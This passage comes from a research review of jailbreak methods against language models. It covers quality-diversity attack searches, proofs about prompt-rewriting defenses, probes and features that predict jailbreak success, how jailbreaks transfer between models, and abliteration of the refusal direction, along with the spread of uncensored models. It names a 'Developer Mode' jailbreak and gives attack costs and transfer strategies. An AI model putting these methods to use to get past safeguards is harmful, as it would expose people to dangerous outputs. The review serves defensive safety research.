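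That would explain the ceiling, but GPT-5-Mini's average score was 0.47, very close to it. For replies that the judges called safe, this implies an average reported probability of about 0.94, which makes little sense as a probability of harm. It would make sense if the judges were reporting confidence in their own verdicts, and a score near 0.50 would then mean a confident "safe". GCG also stopped at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, while other methods reached 1.0 on that model.

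Several of the same researchers mapped GPT-5-Mini again for *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), with GPT-4.1 as the only judge. They report the same peak of exactly 0.5, so a split vote between two judges can't fully explain that score. They also analyzed the map with a failure threshold of 0.30, which put 7 of its 14 filled cells on the unsafe side. The finding that GPT-5-Mini has no failures probably still holds, because no judge seems to have called any of its replies unsafe, but scores below 0.5 may not measure degrees of harm.

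### The equal-budget comparison

Munshi and colleagues gave random search, GCG, PAIR and TAP the same 15,000-query budget as MAP-Elites, then placed the prompts those methods found on the same grid. This is fairer than comparisons that allow one method hundreds of times as many tries as another. It still favors MAP-Elites, because methods are scored partly on how much of the grid they cover. Half the changes MAP-Elites makes move prompts around that grid, while the other methods look for prompts that break the model and aren't designed to spread them across it.

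The number of failing cells reported for GCG on Llama-3-8B is also impossible as defined. Munshi and colleagues report 173, but they also report that GCG covered 7.2% of the grid, which is only 45 cells. Running GCG three times doesn't explain the difference, since three runs would cover at most 135 cells. Perhaps 173 is the number of prompts instead of cells.

The tally for the five additional models has a similar problem. It lists 193 cells that failed on at least one model and 296 that failed on none, which leaves 136 of the 625 unaccounted for. These errors don't affect the main result for MAP-Elites, whose own cell counts are consistent, but they are a reason not to rely on the size of the differences between methods.

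### The proof that rewriting cannot remove every failure

*Manifold of Failure* also makes the much stronger claim that wrappers, a class of defenses that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it, can never remove these failing regions. *The Defense Trilemma* gives the full argument.

Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, let τ be the threshold for failure, and let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. Suppose that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and that f changes smoothly across it. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if some prompts are safe and others unsafe, no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

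- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every rewritten prompt scores below τ.

For example, if the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the wrapper must leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so that prompt scores exactly at the threshold instead of below it. The researchers checked the general proof with the proof checker Lean.

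So far this is hardly alarming. A prompt exactly at the threshold may produce nothing worse than a polite refusal, as Bhatt and colleagues point out. To show that clearly unsafe prompts survive, they need a further condition. Near the fixed point, a continuous wrapper can't move a prompt very far. At distance d it can move the prompt by at most (K + 1)d, where K limits how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts. If the score changes by at most ℓ for each unit the wrapper moves a prompt, the wrapper can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. Prompts therefore stay unsafe wherever the score rises from the threshold with a slope G such that

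G > ℓ(K + 1)

The failing region persists only if the score rises steeply in one direction and the wrapper moves prompts in directions where the score changes much more gradually. This condition never holds if the score is equally steep in every direction.

The experiments give little evidence that real wrappers meet this condition. In *Manifold of Failure*, G is the height of the failing region above the threshold, not a slope, so the inequality compares two different kinds of quantity. With the published estimates for Llama-3-8B, the inequality would hold for the most favorable of the three tested defenses only if ℓ were below about 0.027, while the estimate for overall steepness is 6.75.

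Munshi and colleagues also report that a related bound had "zero violations". The bound is

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L × K × (distance from x to the nearest safe prompt)

where L is the overall steepness. For a prompt one grid step from safety, the same estimates give 0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04, or about −3. Harm scores can't go below zero, so no result could have violated the bound.

Bhatt and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first used a "defense" that changes nothing, so all 66 failing cells still failed. Only one test checked a nontrivial prediction of the theorem on a working wrapper. They designed that wrapper to push points almost sideways along the slope instead of down it, and the predicted three cells remained unsafe. This confirms the mathematics, but only for an impractical wrapper.

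The results for the three real defenses on Llama-3-8B are more informative. The first defense was a filter based on perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), the second paraphrased each prompt, and the third used safety principles to rewrite prompts. The cell counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Defense | Cells filled | Failing cells | Share of the original 370 still failing |
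|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 329 | 310 | 76.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 318 | 283 | 70.0% |
| Principle-based rewriting | 117 | 107 | 27.3% |

Principle-based rewriting emptied most of the map and cut the number of failing cells by 71%. Munshi and colleagues stress that 91.5% of filled cells still failed, barely less than the 93.9% before. None of the defenses solved the problem, and the worst score stayed at 1.0, but principle-based rewriting clearly made failures harder to find.

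### Blocking and retraining

Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover filters that block a prompt outright, filters that check the model's output, human review, or changes to the model's training. It does not apply to blocking filters because they are discontinuous, so they can pass one prompt unchanged and stop a nearly identical one. The paper's counterexample leaves every point below 0.5 unchanged and sends all others to zero, which makes every prompt safe without altering any that were already safe.

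*Manifold of Failure* goes too far when it concludes that shrinking the failing region much requires a "discontinuous, utility-harming defense". The theorem shows that such a defense must be discontinuous or harm utility, but it need not do both. A perfect blocking filter, for example, would be discontinuous without harming utility. Real filters are far from perfect because they misjudge prompts, not because they are discontinuous.

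Output filters make mistakes too, as Llama Guard did against TAP, but they can work very well when the content to block is easy to recognize. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't carry over to jailbreaks in general, because a program can find a known password much more easily than it can recognize dangerous advice.

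*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), the first work to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models, provides the best evidence on retraining. The researchers generated 1,500 attack prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them, and tested it on the other 300. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

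The two figures apply to different attackers. One with only the old collection would almost never succeed, much like a spammer with an old list of good words, but one who could run a new search would still find many attacks that work. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and training to lower the rate further.

When Mitra replayed prompts found on one generation of Gemma against another, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful replies. Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 in every run, even though it is newer, but three runs per model are too few to establish a difference statistically.

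### How Rainbow Teaming differs

Rainbow Teaming uses the same basic algorithm as *Manifold of Failure* but a coarser grid, with ten kinds of harm along one axis and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. The program first picks an empty or weak cell, then uses a language model to write a prompt for it. This avoids classifying the prompt afterwards but assumes that the prompt fits the cell. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two less protected models.

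A judge model compares the replies to the old and new prompts directly and picks the worse reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred this to a numerical score because a prompt can reach the top of a fixed scale, after which the search cannot detect a better one. Munshi and colleagues ran into this limit with Llama-3-8B, whose cells averaged 0.93 out of 1.

Rainbow Teaming also rejects a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the program reused much the same prompts across many cells, which made it a worse tool even though its success rate rose to 99%.

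Later versions changed other parts of the method. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the original for storing only one prompt per cell, and *T-MAP* (2026) applies a grid of risks and attack styles to agents that use software tools.

Rainbow Teaming counts any unsafe reply as a success, but an attacker usually has a particular request in mind, so success on the grid is weaker evidence that a targeted attack would work. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 specific harmful requests, with four replies per prompt, one classifier confirmed 66 successes covering 41 of the requests. A second classifier, made for that set of requests, confirmed only eight successes covering seven requests.

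Prompts often transferred between models, but the rate depended on the source and target models. Two-thirds of the prompts found on Llama 3-Instruct 8B also worked on GPT-4o when the researchers judged each prompt by the worst of four replies. Only 1% of the prompts found on Mistral 7B, a less protected model, worked on Llama 2-chat 7B. A published collection of prompts from a well-defended model is therefore likely to be more useful to attackers than one from a weak model.

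### A smaller study of four other models

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran a small version of the search on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training. The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of attack strategy, text encoding and prompt length, and the search filled 36. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each failed against some combinations, though not the same ones, while Devstral failed against every strategy.

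Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied. Its replies were neither clear refusals nor useful answers, and they scored 0.4 with every strategy. Because no cell scored higher than another, the scores could not guide the search toward more promising prompts. If this result holds up, a developer can slow down automated attackers by changing how a model declines, as well as how often.

The evidence for it is thin. The judge mostly looked for stock refusal phrases, and Mitra estimated from 50 replies that it misjudged about 12% of replies. Every prompt contained the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request, so "success" meant only that a model had complied. In the Gemma study, Mitra found that counting every non-refusal as a success overstates harmful success two- to threefold.

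### What the researchers released

The placeholder made publication easier. Mitra released the code and the stored results for each model, including the strategy, encoding and score of each attack. Those files contain no harmful instructions, but they show which combinations worked on which model, and an attacker can replace the placeholder with a real request.

Munshi and colleagues released their mapping code and overall maps but withheld the winning prompt in each cell, which they considered the easiest part to weaponize. They chose models whose developers have channels for reporting flaws. Their appendix still lists the twelve cells with the most severe failures across all five additional models and charts the most common words in successful attacks.

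Withholding the prompts protects a model only while new ones are expensive to make. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo in a little over two hours for about $15. Their 400 evaluations filled 82 cells, 66 of which were failing. At the same rate, a full run of 15,000 evaluations would cost around $560. Many attackers could afford that, though they would find far fewer failures for the money in a model that fails less often.

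Samvelyan and colleagues were more open. They published excerpts of successful prompts, put more examples on a website, and described the algorithm in enough detail for others to rebuild it. They thought misuse was unlikely because the method needs a lot of computing power and is poorly suited to producing one particular harmful answer. The $15 map has weakened the first reason. Their own test still supports the second, since 1,000 prompts succeeded on as few as seven of the 100 specific requests.

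## Prompt features that predict whether a jailbreak works

The searches described so far find prompts that break a particular model. An attacker would gain more from knowing what successful prompts have in common, since that might point to jailbreaks nobody has tried. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) looked for common features inside five small open-weight models. The study applied 35 kinds of attack to 300 harmful requests and also tested the unaltered requests, for a total of 10,800 attempts. An automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful. Between 4.8% and 35.9% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and no single attack was the strongest on all five.

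### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. These probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, using only the activations at the last token (a word or part of one) of the prompt, before the model had written any of its reply. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

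P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Kirch and colleagues also trained non-linear probes, small neural networks that can detect interactions between activations.

They first tested the probes on new prompts from the attack types in the training data. About half of these prompts were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Then they left each of the ten most successful attack types out of the training data in turn. The table gives the results for linear probes.

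| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy on familiar attack types | Average accuracy on a left-out attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81% | 41% |

A probe could reduce the number of tries an attacker needs with familiar attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe flagged 90% of the successful jailbreaks and 17% of the failures. If 8% of all attempts succeed, about 32% of the flagged ones will, so an attacker who tried only flagged prompts would need about 3 tries per success instead of 12 or 13. But the probe reads the model's activations, which requires access to the weights, and an attacker with that access could use GCG instead.

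Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the type of attack. On Ministral 8B, some attack types almost never worked and others worked more than 90% of the time, so a probe that could only tell the types apart would predict success well. Such a probe would have little basis for predicting whether a new type of attack would work.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, though they add that a universal feature might still exist in a form their probes can't detect. Their test could also underrate a useful probe. Each left-out set appears to contain all 300 attempts with one attack, however many succeeded, so a probe that ranked those prompts correctly could still score badly by predicting too many successes. An attacker deciding what to try first needs only the ranking.

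Detecting harmful requests is a related but different task, and probes trained for it also do poorly on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. The researchers then made the requests harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When the researchers rephrased these harmless versions, the probes classified at least 83% correctly. Because only the wording changed, this is causal evidence about what the probes respond to, but it doesn't show what the language models respond to.

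Part of that collapse may come from the score cutoff a probe uses to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) scored probes on ranking alone, measured as the chance that a malicious prompt gets a higher score than a harmless one. On HarmBench, one of the two collections that had defeated Wang and colleagues' probes, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% without training on any HarmBench prompts. Training on a dozen other datasets must have helped as well. David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, then added a short instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it, which raised the HarmBench score to 91%. The average gain across datasets was at most about 4 points.

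So probes can carry over to new data better than raw accuracy suggests, but they are still unreliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared probes with language-model classifiers for detecting requests related to cyberattacks. No method was best on every kind of unfamiliar input, and adversarial attacks got past every method more than 1% of the time.

### Using a probe to change behavior

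An accurate probe may rely on activations that accompany successful jailbreaks without helping to cause them. To test for causation, Kirch and colleagues altered a model's activations until the probe predicted either success or failure, then checked whether the model's behavior changed to match. They used 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak and kept only alterations that left the model's score on a general-knowledge test about the same.

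Without alteration, the five models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Alterations guided by non-linear probes raised that average to 41% in one direction and cut it to 4.8% in the other. Alterations guided by linear probes raised it only to 27.8% and cut it only to 15.2%, even though the linear probes had predicted the success of familiar attacks at least as accurately as the non-linear ones on every model. A probe's predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much alterations guided by it changed compliance.

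The same procedure also had a much larger effect in Gemma 7B than in Qwen 2.5 7B. It raised Gemma's compliance from 21% to 53% or lowered it to zero, while Qwen's rose from 14% to only 20% or fell to 12%.

These experiments are causal evidence that the altered activations affect compliance. They don't establish that ordinary jailbreaks work by altering the same activations, because the requests contained no jailbreak. The main comparison also lacks random alterations of the same size, which would have shown how much the direction of the alteration mattered. For an attacker, the method was no improvement on the strongest written jailbreak for each model, which achieved 49% compliance on average and needed no access to activations.

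### Features that an attacker can type

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, studied the wording of prompts, which any attacker can change. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and tried the results on seven models, for 35,000 attempts. They labeled each prompt with 37 readable features, such as its tone and the number of steps in the task, then used a program to infer a graph of which features cause which outcomes. In the graph, the number of steps and whether the prompt assigns an idealized character are among the main direct causes of harmful answers.

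The claim that these features are causes rests on the program's assumptions, because nobody assigned the features at random and each template combines several of them. The graph is also of limited use to an attacker, because four of the five main causes it lists for harmful answers are also among the five main causes it lists for refusals. An attacker would learn that these features matter, but not which way to change them.

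Pan and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the features in the graph, then compared success rates before and after rewriting on four open-weight models. On their own prompts, the rate rose by about 1 to 4 percentage points. On an outside benchmark, it rose from 11.0% to 26.8% for Baichuan2 but only from 1.0% to 1.2% for Llama 3. Padding prompts to a similar length had little effect, so length alone does not explain the gains.

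The rewriting clearly caused some of the extra successes, but a rewrite changes many things at once. A fairer test of the graph would compare this rewriter with one strengthening features that are unimportant according to the graph. Pan and colleagues also used the same data for defense, training another model to extract the underlying request from a disguised prompt. With this model in place, the rewritten attacks succeeded only 5% of the time on the team's own prompts.

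### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If jailbreaks work in different ways, explaining them one by one may make more sense. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents a method for this called LOCA. It starts with a request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers, then looks for the smallest set of changes to the activations that makes the model refuse the jailbreak version too.

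Each change is a swap. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, supplies the list of features to choose from. A swap takes one feature at one token of the jailbreak prompt and gives it the strength it had at a matching token of the refused prompt. The search runs as follows:

1. The program runs both prompts and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible first token of its reply.
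2. For every token and feature, it estimates how much a swap would narrow the gap between the two sets of probabilities. The estimate multiplies the slope of the gap along that feature by the difference in the feature's strength between the two prompts.
3. It makes the most promising swap, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

Recalculating after each swap lets LOCA account for how one swap can make another more or less useful. Kumar and Ahuja adapted two earlier methods, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Yeo and colleagues, to the same task and compared LOCA with them. Both earlier methods average part of the estimate across tokens and choose all their swaps at once.

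All the prompts came from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal after 6 to 8 swaps on average. It needed about 9 swaps on Gemma 3 27B, 10 on Qwen 3 8B and 12 on Gemma 2 2B in the parts of those models where it worked well. The earlier methods usually failed even after 20 swaps.

In one example, a jailbreak that told Llama to act in a special "Developer Mode" got it to answer a request about acquiring firearms illegally. Two swaps made Llama refuse again. One strengthened a feature that is usually active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that is usually active on harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak made the request look more like a harmless programming task.

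The causal part of this explanation is fairly secure, since making the swaps changed the output. The interpretation is less certain because the features are named for the kinds of text on which they are active, which is only a correlation. When the researchers analyzed the same jailbreak at an earlier stage of the model's computation, they needed five swaps, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. They suspect they misread that feature.

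LOCA can also miscount refusals, because it checks whether the first token matches the first token of the original refusal, and a model can begin by declining and then answer anyway. In about 10% of suitable Llama pairs, the refused prompt and the jailbreak already produced the same first token. LOCA still outperformed the earlier methods in a smaller test that judged complete replies. Kumar and Ahuja also found that matching tokens between the two prompts at random worked about as well as matching them by position or similarity. Most tokens in a refused prompt may carry some general signal of danger, in which case a swap may work by importing that signal without undoing what the particular jailbreak did.

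An explanation of one prompt may fail on the next because the swaps apply to particular tokens and take their values from the refused version of the original prompt. Another jailbreak may suppress different features, and the same jailbreak may act differently on a request about violence than on one about hacking. The search takes the best-looking swap at each step, so it may not find the smallest set, and a different set may work equally well. An attacker would also have to find wording that produces the opposite changes.

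### Choosing a model to test or attack

A tester or an attacker can look for the model most vulnerable to jailbreaks instead of the prompt most likely to work. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted this vulnerability from how similarly models answer the same questions, using only black-box access.

Their method sends the same m questions to every model and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a_j and b_j are the average lists for two models' replies to question j, the distance between the models is

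D = √[(1/m) × Σ ‖a_j − b_j‖²]

Two models are close together if they give similar replies to every question. The method uses these distances to place the models on a map with a few dimensions. It then predicts a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of other models on the map, and combines this prediction with the share of the m questions that produced a jailbreak.

Helm and colleagues had replies from 82 models by 24 providers to 2,622 attack prompts. They tested the predictions on the 79 models with complete data, repeatedly treating 50 as known and 29 as new. One task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models, scored on a measure where a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 queries per new model and 0.94 with 50, using at least 98% fewer queries than the full test.

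Similarity contributed little to the result with 50 queries. Counting how many of 50 random prompts succeed usually estimates the true rate to within about 7 points, and adding similarity reduced the average error by only 0.3 points. With five queries, where a simple count can easily be off by 20 points, adding similarity reduced the average error by about 5 points. Similarity is most useful to someone who has many models to check and can send only a few queries to each.

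A company with hundreds of versions of a product could use such predictions to decide which ones to test fully first. An attacker could use them to decide which model to try, and sending ten queries to each of the 79 models would take only 790 in total. Questions with no harmful content located models on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. A defender can therefore profile a model without sending it dangerous requests, but an attacker could also do so without sending anything suspicious. The attacker would need other models' replies and success rates as reference points, which a published dataset could supply.

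The predictions have limits for both. They estimate what share of a fixed set of single-message prompts will succeed, so a model with a low estimate could still fail against an attacker who adapts. The main judge counted nearly any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, although a language-model judge ranked the models similarly. The model that is easiest to jailbreak may be of little use to an attacker who needs a capable one.

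These findings are correlational, since resembling a vulnerable model doesn't make a model vulnerable. A second experiment gives causal evidence that system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, affect how often attacks succeed. Helm and colleagues ran one small Gemma model with 100 different system prompts and changed nothing else. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A model's published score may therefore be a poor guide to the vulnerability of a particular product built on it.

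Helm and colleagues also tested whether defenses carry over between similar models. For each defense, they placed an example of a refused request before the user's prompt, using an example that worked well on one model. Borrowing the defense from the most similar model cut attack success by 32.7 points on average, compared with 28.6 points for a defense from another model by the same company. With the language-model judge, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. The defenses also reduced compliance with harmless requests, from 73% to 41% on the models for which the researchers had optimized them.

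### Moving a jailbreak between models

Similarity between models could also help an attacker predict whether a jailbreak found on one will work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models with 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They measured similarity from activations. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. If G and H are the sets of neighboring pairs for two models, their similarity is

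|G ∩ H| / |G ∪ H|

which is 1 when the models agree on every neighbor and 0 when they agree on none.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This relationship was never weak between highly similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones, so low similarity doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak will fail to transfer.

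Angell and colleagues then tested whether making two models more similar would help jailbreaks transfer between them. In each of three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's replies to harmless instructions, and used the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. Similarity rose in every pair, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model also worked better on the model it had imitated, whether they came from the fixed collection or from a new search.

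This is causal evidence that imitation improves transfer. The evidence that similarity itself is responsible is weaker, because the training changed much else about the models and the improvement did not closely follow measured similarity. The improvement matters more to an attacker than its cause, because an attacker could in principle collect a closed model's answers to harmless questions, train an open model on them and search for jailbreaks there. Angell and colleagues tried this only with open-weight targets.

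A map is therefore most reliable when an attacker is trying new prompts of a type it already covers. It is less reliable on another model, unless the two models are known to be similar, and least reliable for finding a new type of attack. Defenders have the same problem, since a monitor trained on known attacks may miss new types. The causal evidence on attacks in these studies comes entirely from open-weight models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. For the leading commercial models, it remains unknown whether the features that predict a jailbreak also cause it to work.

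## The refusal direction, an internal finding about open-weight models

Probes trained on some jailbreaks often fail on new kinds, which suggests there are many ways to get past a model's refusals. The refusals themselves may have a simpler basis. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one pattern in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Attackers and defenders both used the finding, and one of the researchers later reassessed the decision to publish it.

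### One direction that controls refusal

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The refusal direction runs from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones, the refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Only the first number would help tell the two kinds of request apart.

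By itself, this difference is only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues tested what happened when they changed it. When they kept activations from varying along the refusal direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list five books about machine learning because that would be "unethical and potentially harmful". The researchers announced the result in a forum post in April 2024, and their full paper reported it for 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They did not claim to know what the direction represents, which could be something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

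Removing refusals in this way is commonly called "abliteration". In the unprotected models tested in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), it lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, to as low as 13.63%.

The 2024 paper's report of minimal effects on the models' other abilities now looks too optimistic, at least for how models make decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and altered versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model on a decision task. The originals never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any change in the altered versions was a side effect. The altered Gemma model expressed less confidence in its decisions than the original, and the altered Qwen model expressed more.

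### Many features behind one direction

A single direction can be enough to switch refusals off without being the whole mechanism. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

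Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to search Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of individual features whose suppression made the model comply with harmful prompts. The sets they found worked on 33% of 861 harmful prompts for Gemma and 70% for Llama. The choice of features mattered, since suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced five jailbreaks on Gemma and none on Llama.

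Many of the features in these sets, 77 of Llama's 110 and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Suppressing an inactive feature should change nothing, yet when the researchers left these features out of the suppressed sets, the success rate fell to about 43% for Llama and 12% for Gemma. It fell because suppressing the active features caused some of the inactive ones to switch on and restore the refusal. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features switched on in this way.

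This is an interaction like those described at the start of the report. A map made by suppressing one feature at a time would show no effect from the dormant features, even though a jailbreak may fail unless they are suppressed too. Developers might be able to strengthen this natural backup, but Prakash and colleagues left the study of its benefits and risks for later work.

Feature maps of this kind are also hard to interpret. Most of the critical features had labels about programming or punctuation. When human annotators judged which kinds of harm a feature concerned, their answers matched its activation pattern only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features, so a second autoencoder could produce a rather different map.

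Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, looked for features that make a model's answers more harmful. Using 265 harmful prompts, they found groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that were active on the harmful words and strengthened them while the model replied. The reply became more harmful than the original in 17.4% of about 10,300 trials, compared with 6.0% when they strengthened the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts. They conclude that the vulnerable features are mostly specific to one prompt.

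If so, an attacker could not reuse a list of these features widely. But the comparison does not establish this. A harmless rewrite gives the model nothing harmful to comply with, so replies would probably be less harmful even if the features worked on every harmful prompt. A better test would apply the features found on one harmful prompt to another. It would also help to know how often strengthening random features makes replies more harmful, since the groups that worked included features for weather forecasts and graphics code. In a larger Gemma model, the effects were small.

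### The decision to publish

In the 2024 post, Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing their new way to jailbreak a model's weights created no new risk. Earlier research had shown that anyone with the weights could cheaply undo a model's safety training by retraining it on harmful examples. Their method was simpler and cheaper but not the first of its kind. The developers of all the models they studied had also released versions without any safety training.

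The researchers also saw benefits in the result, which added to the evidence that safety training is fragile. They hoped this evidence would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models and encourage work on stronger safeguards.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had expected the method to make little difference, because anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model could retrain one and share it with everyone else. "I was wrong on that one," Nanda wrote in a later review, "there was real demand!" By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had "abliterated" in their names, and three had more than 100,000 downloads each. Nanda guessed that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than retraining and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

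Nanda still thinks that jailbroken open-weight models would have been available without the paper, and that its influence on research outweighs its other effects. The paper had more than 400 citations and had inspired at least some work at every leading AI company. Nanda was less sure that greater awareness of fragile safeguards had changed any decisions, although this was one of the main benefits the researchers had hoped for.

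### Models without refusals

Good evidence supports Nanda's view that such models would have existed anyway. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones each month was already growing in April 2023, a year before the post, and rose from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted more narrowly, separating original uncensored models from repackaged copies. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. The originals were made by retraining as well as by abliteration. Copying makes the models hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of the copies was no longer on Hugging Face after the data collection ended, but other people's copies remained in circulation.

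Removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of its internals or of retraining until an automated tool appeared in November 2025. Production of original models with refusals removed then rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

It is less clear whether the extra models led to more use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended uncensored models. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and tracked how easy the models were to install. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The 25% is rough because a single language model classified the applications and nobody checked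 its labels against human judgments.

The 2024 finding does not account for all of the recent growth either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that the tool's default method no longer relies on directions. It also reports that not all newer open-weight models resist the removal of refusals better than their predecessors.

### What the finding added for attackers

The refusal direction made it easier to remove refusals from a model, which anyone with the weights could already do by retraining it. This makes little difference to a skilled attacker who wants one uncensored model, and almost none to someone who only wants to use such a model, because they can download a copy. It probably has more effect on how many models people alter and how soon after release they do it.

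The refusal direction also gave attackers a way around defenses against retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two such defenses, and using the direction to remove refusals still succeeded 80% of the time against one and 76% against the other. Retraining can also defeat defenses against abliteration. *INSEP* (2026) found that after a short period of harmful retraining, every defended model it tested, including those with defenses against abliteration, had a harm score within 0.07 of the undefended model's. A developer therefore has to block both attacks, because an attacker needs only one to work.

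Knowledge of a model's internals can also help an attacker who changes only the input. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports that this knowledge can shorten the search for adversarial inputs from hours to minutes.

### Defenses built on the finding

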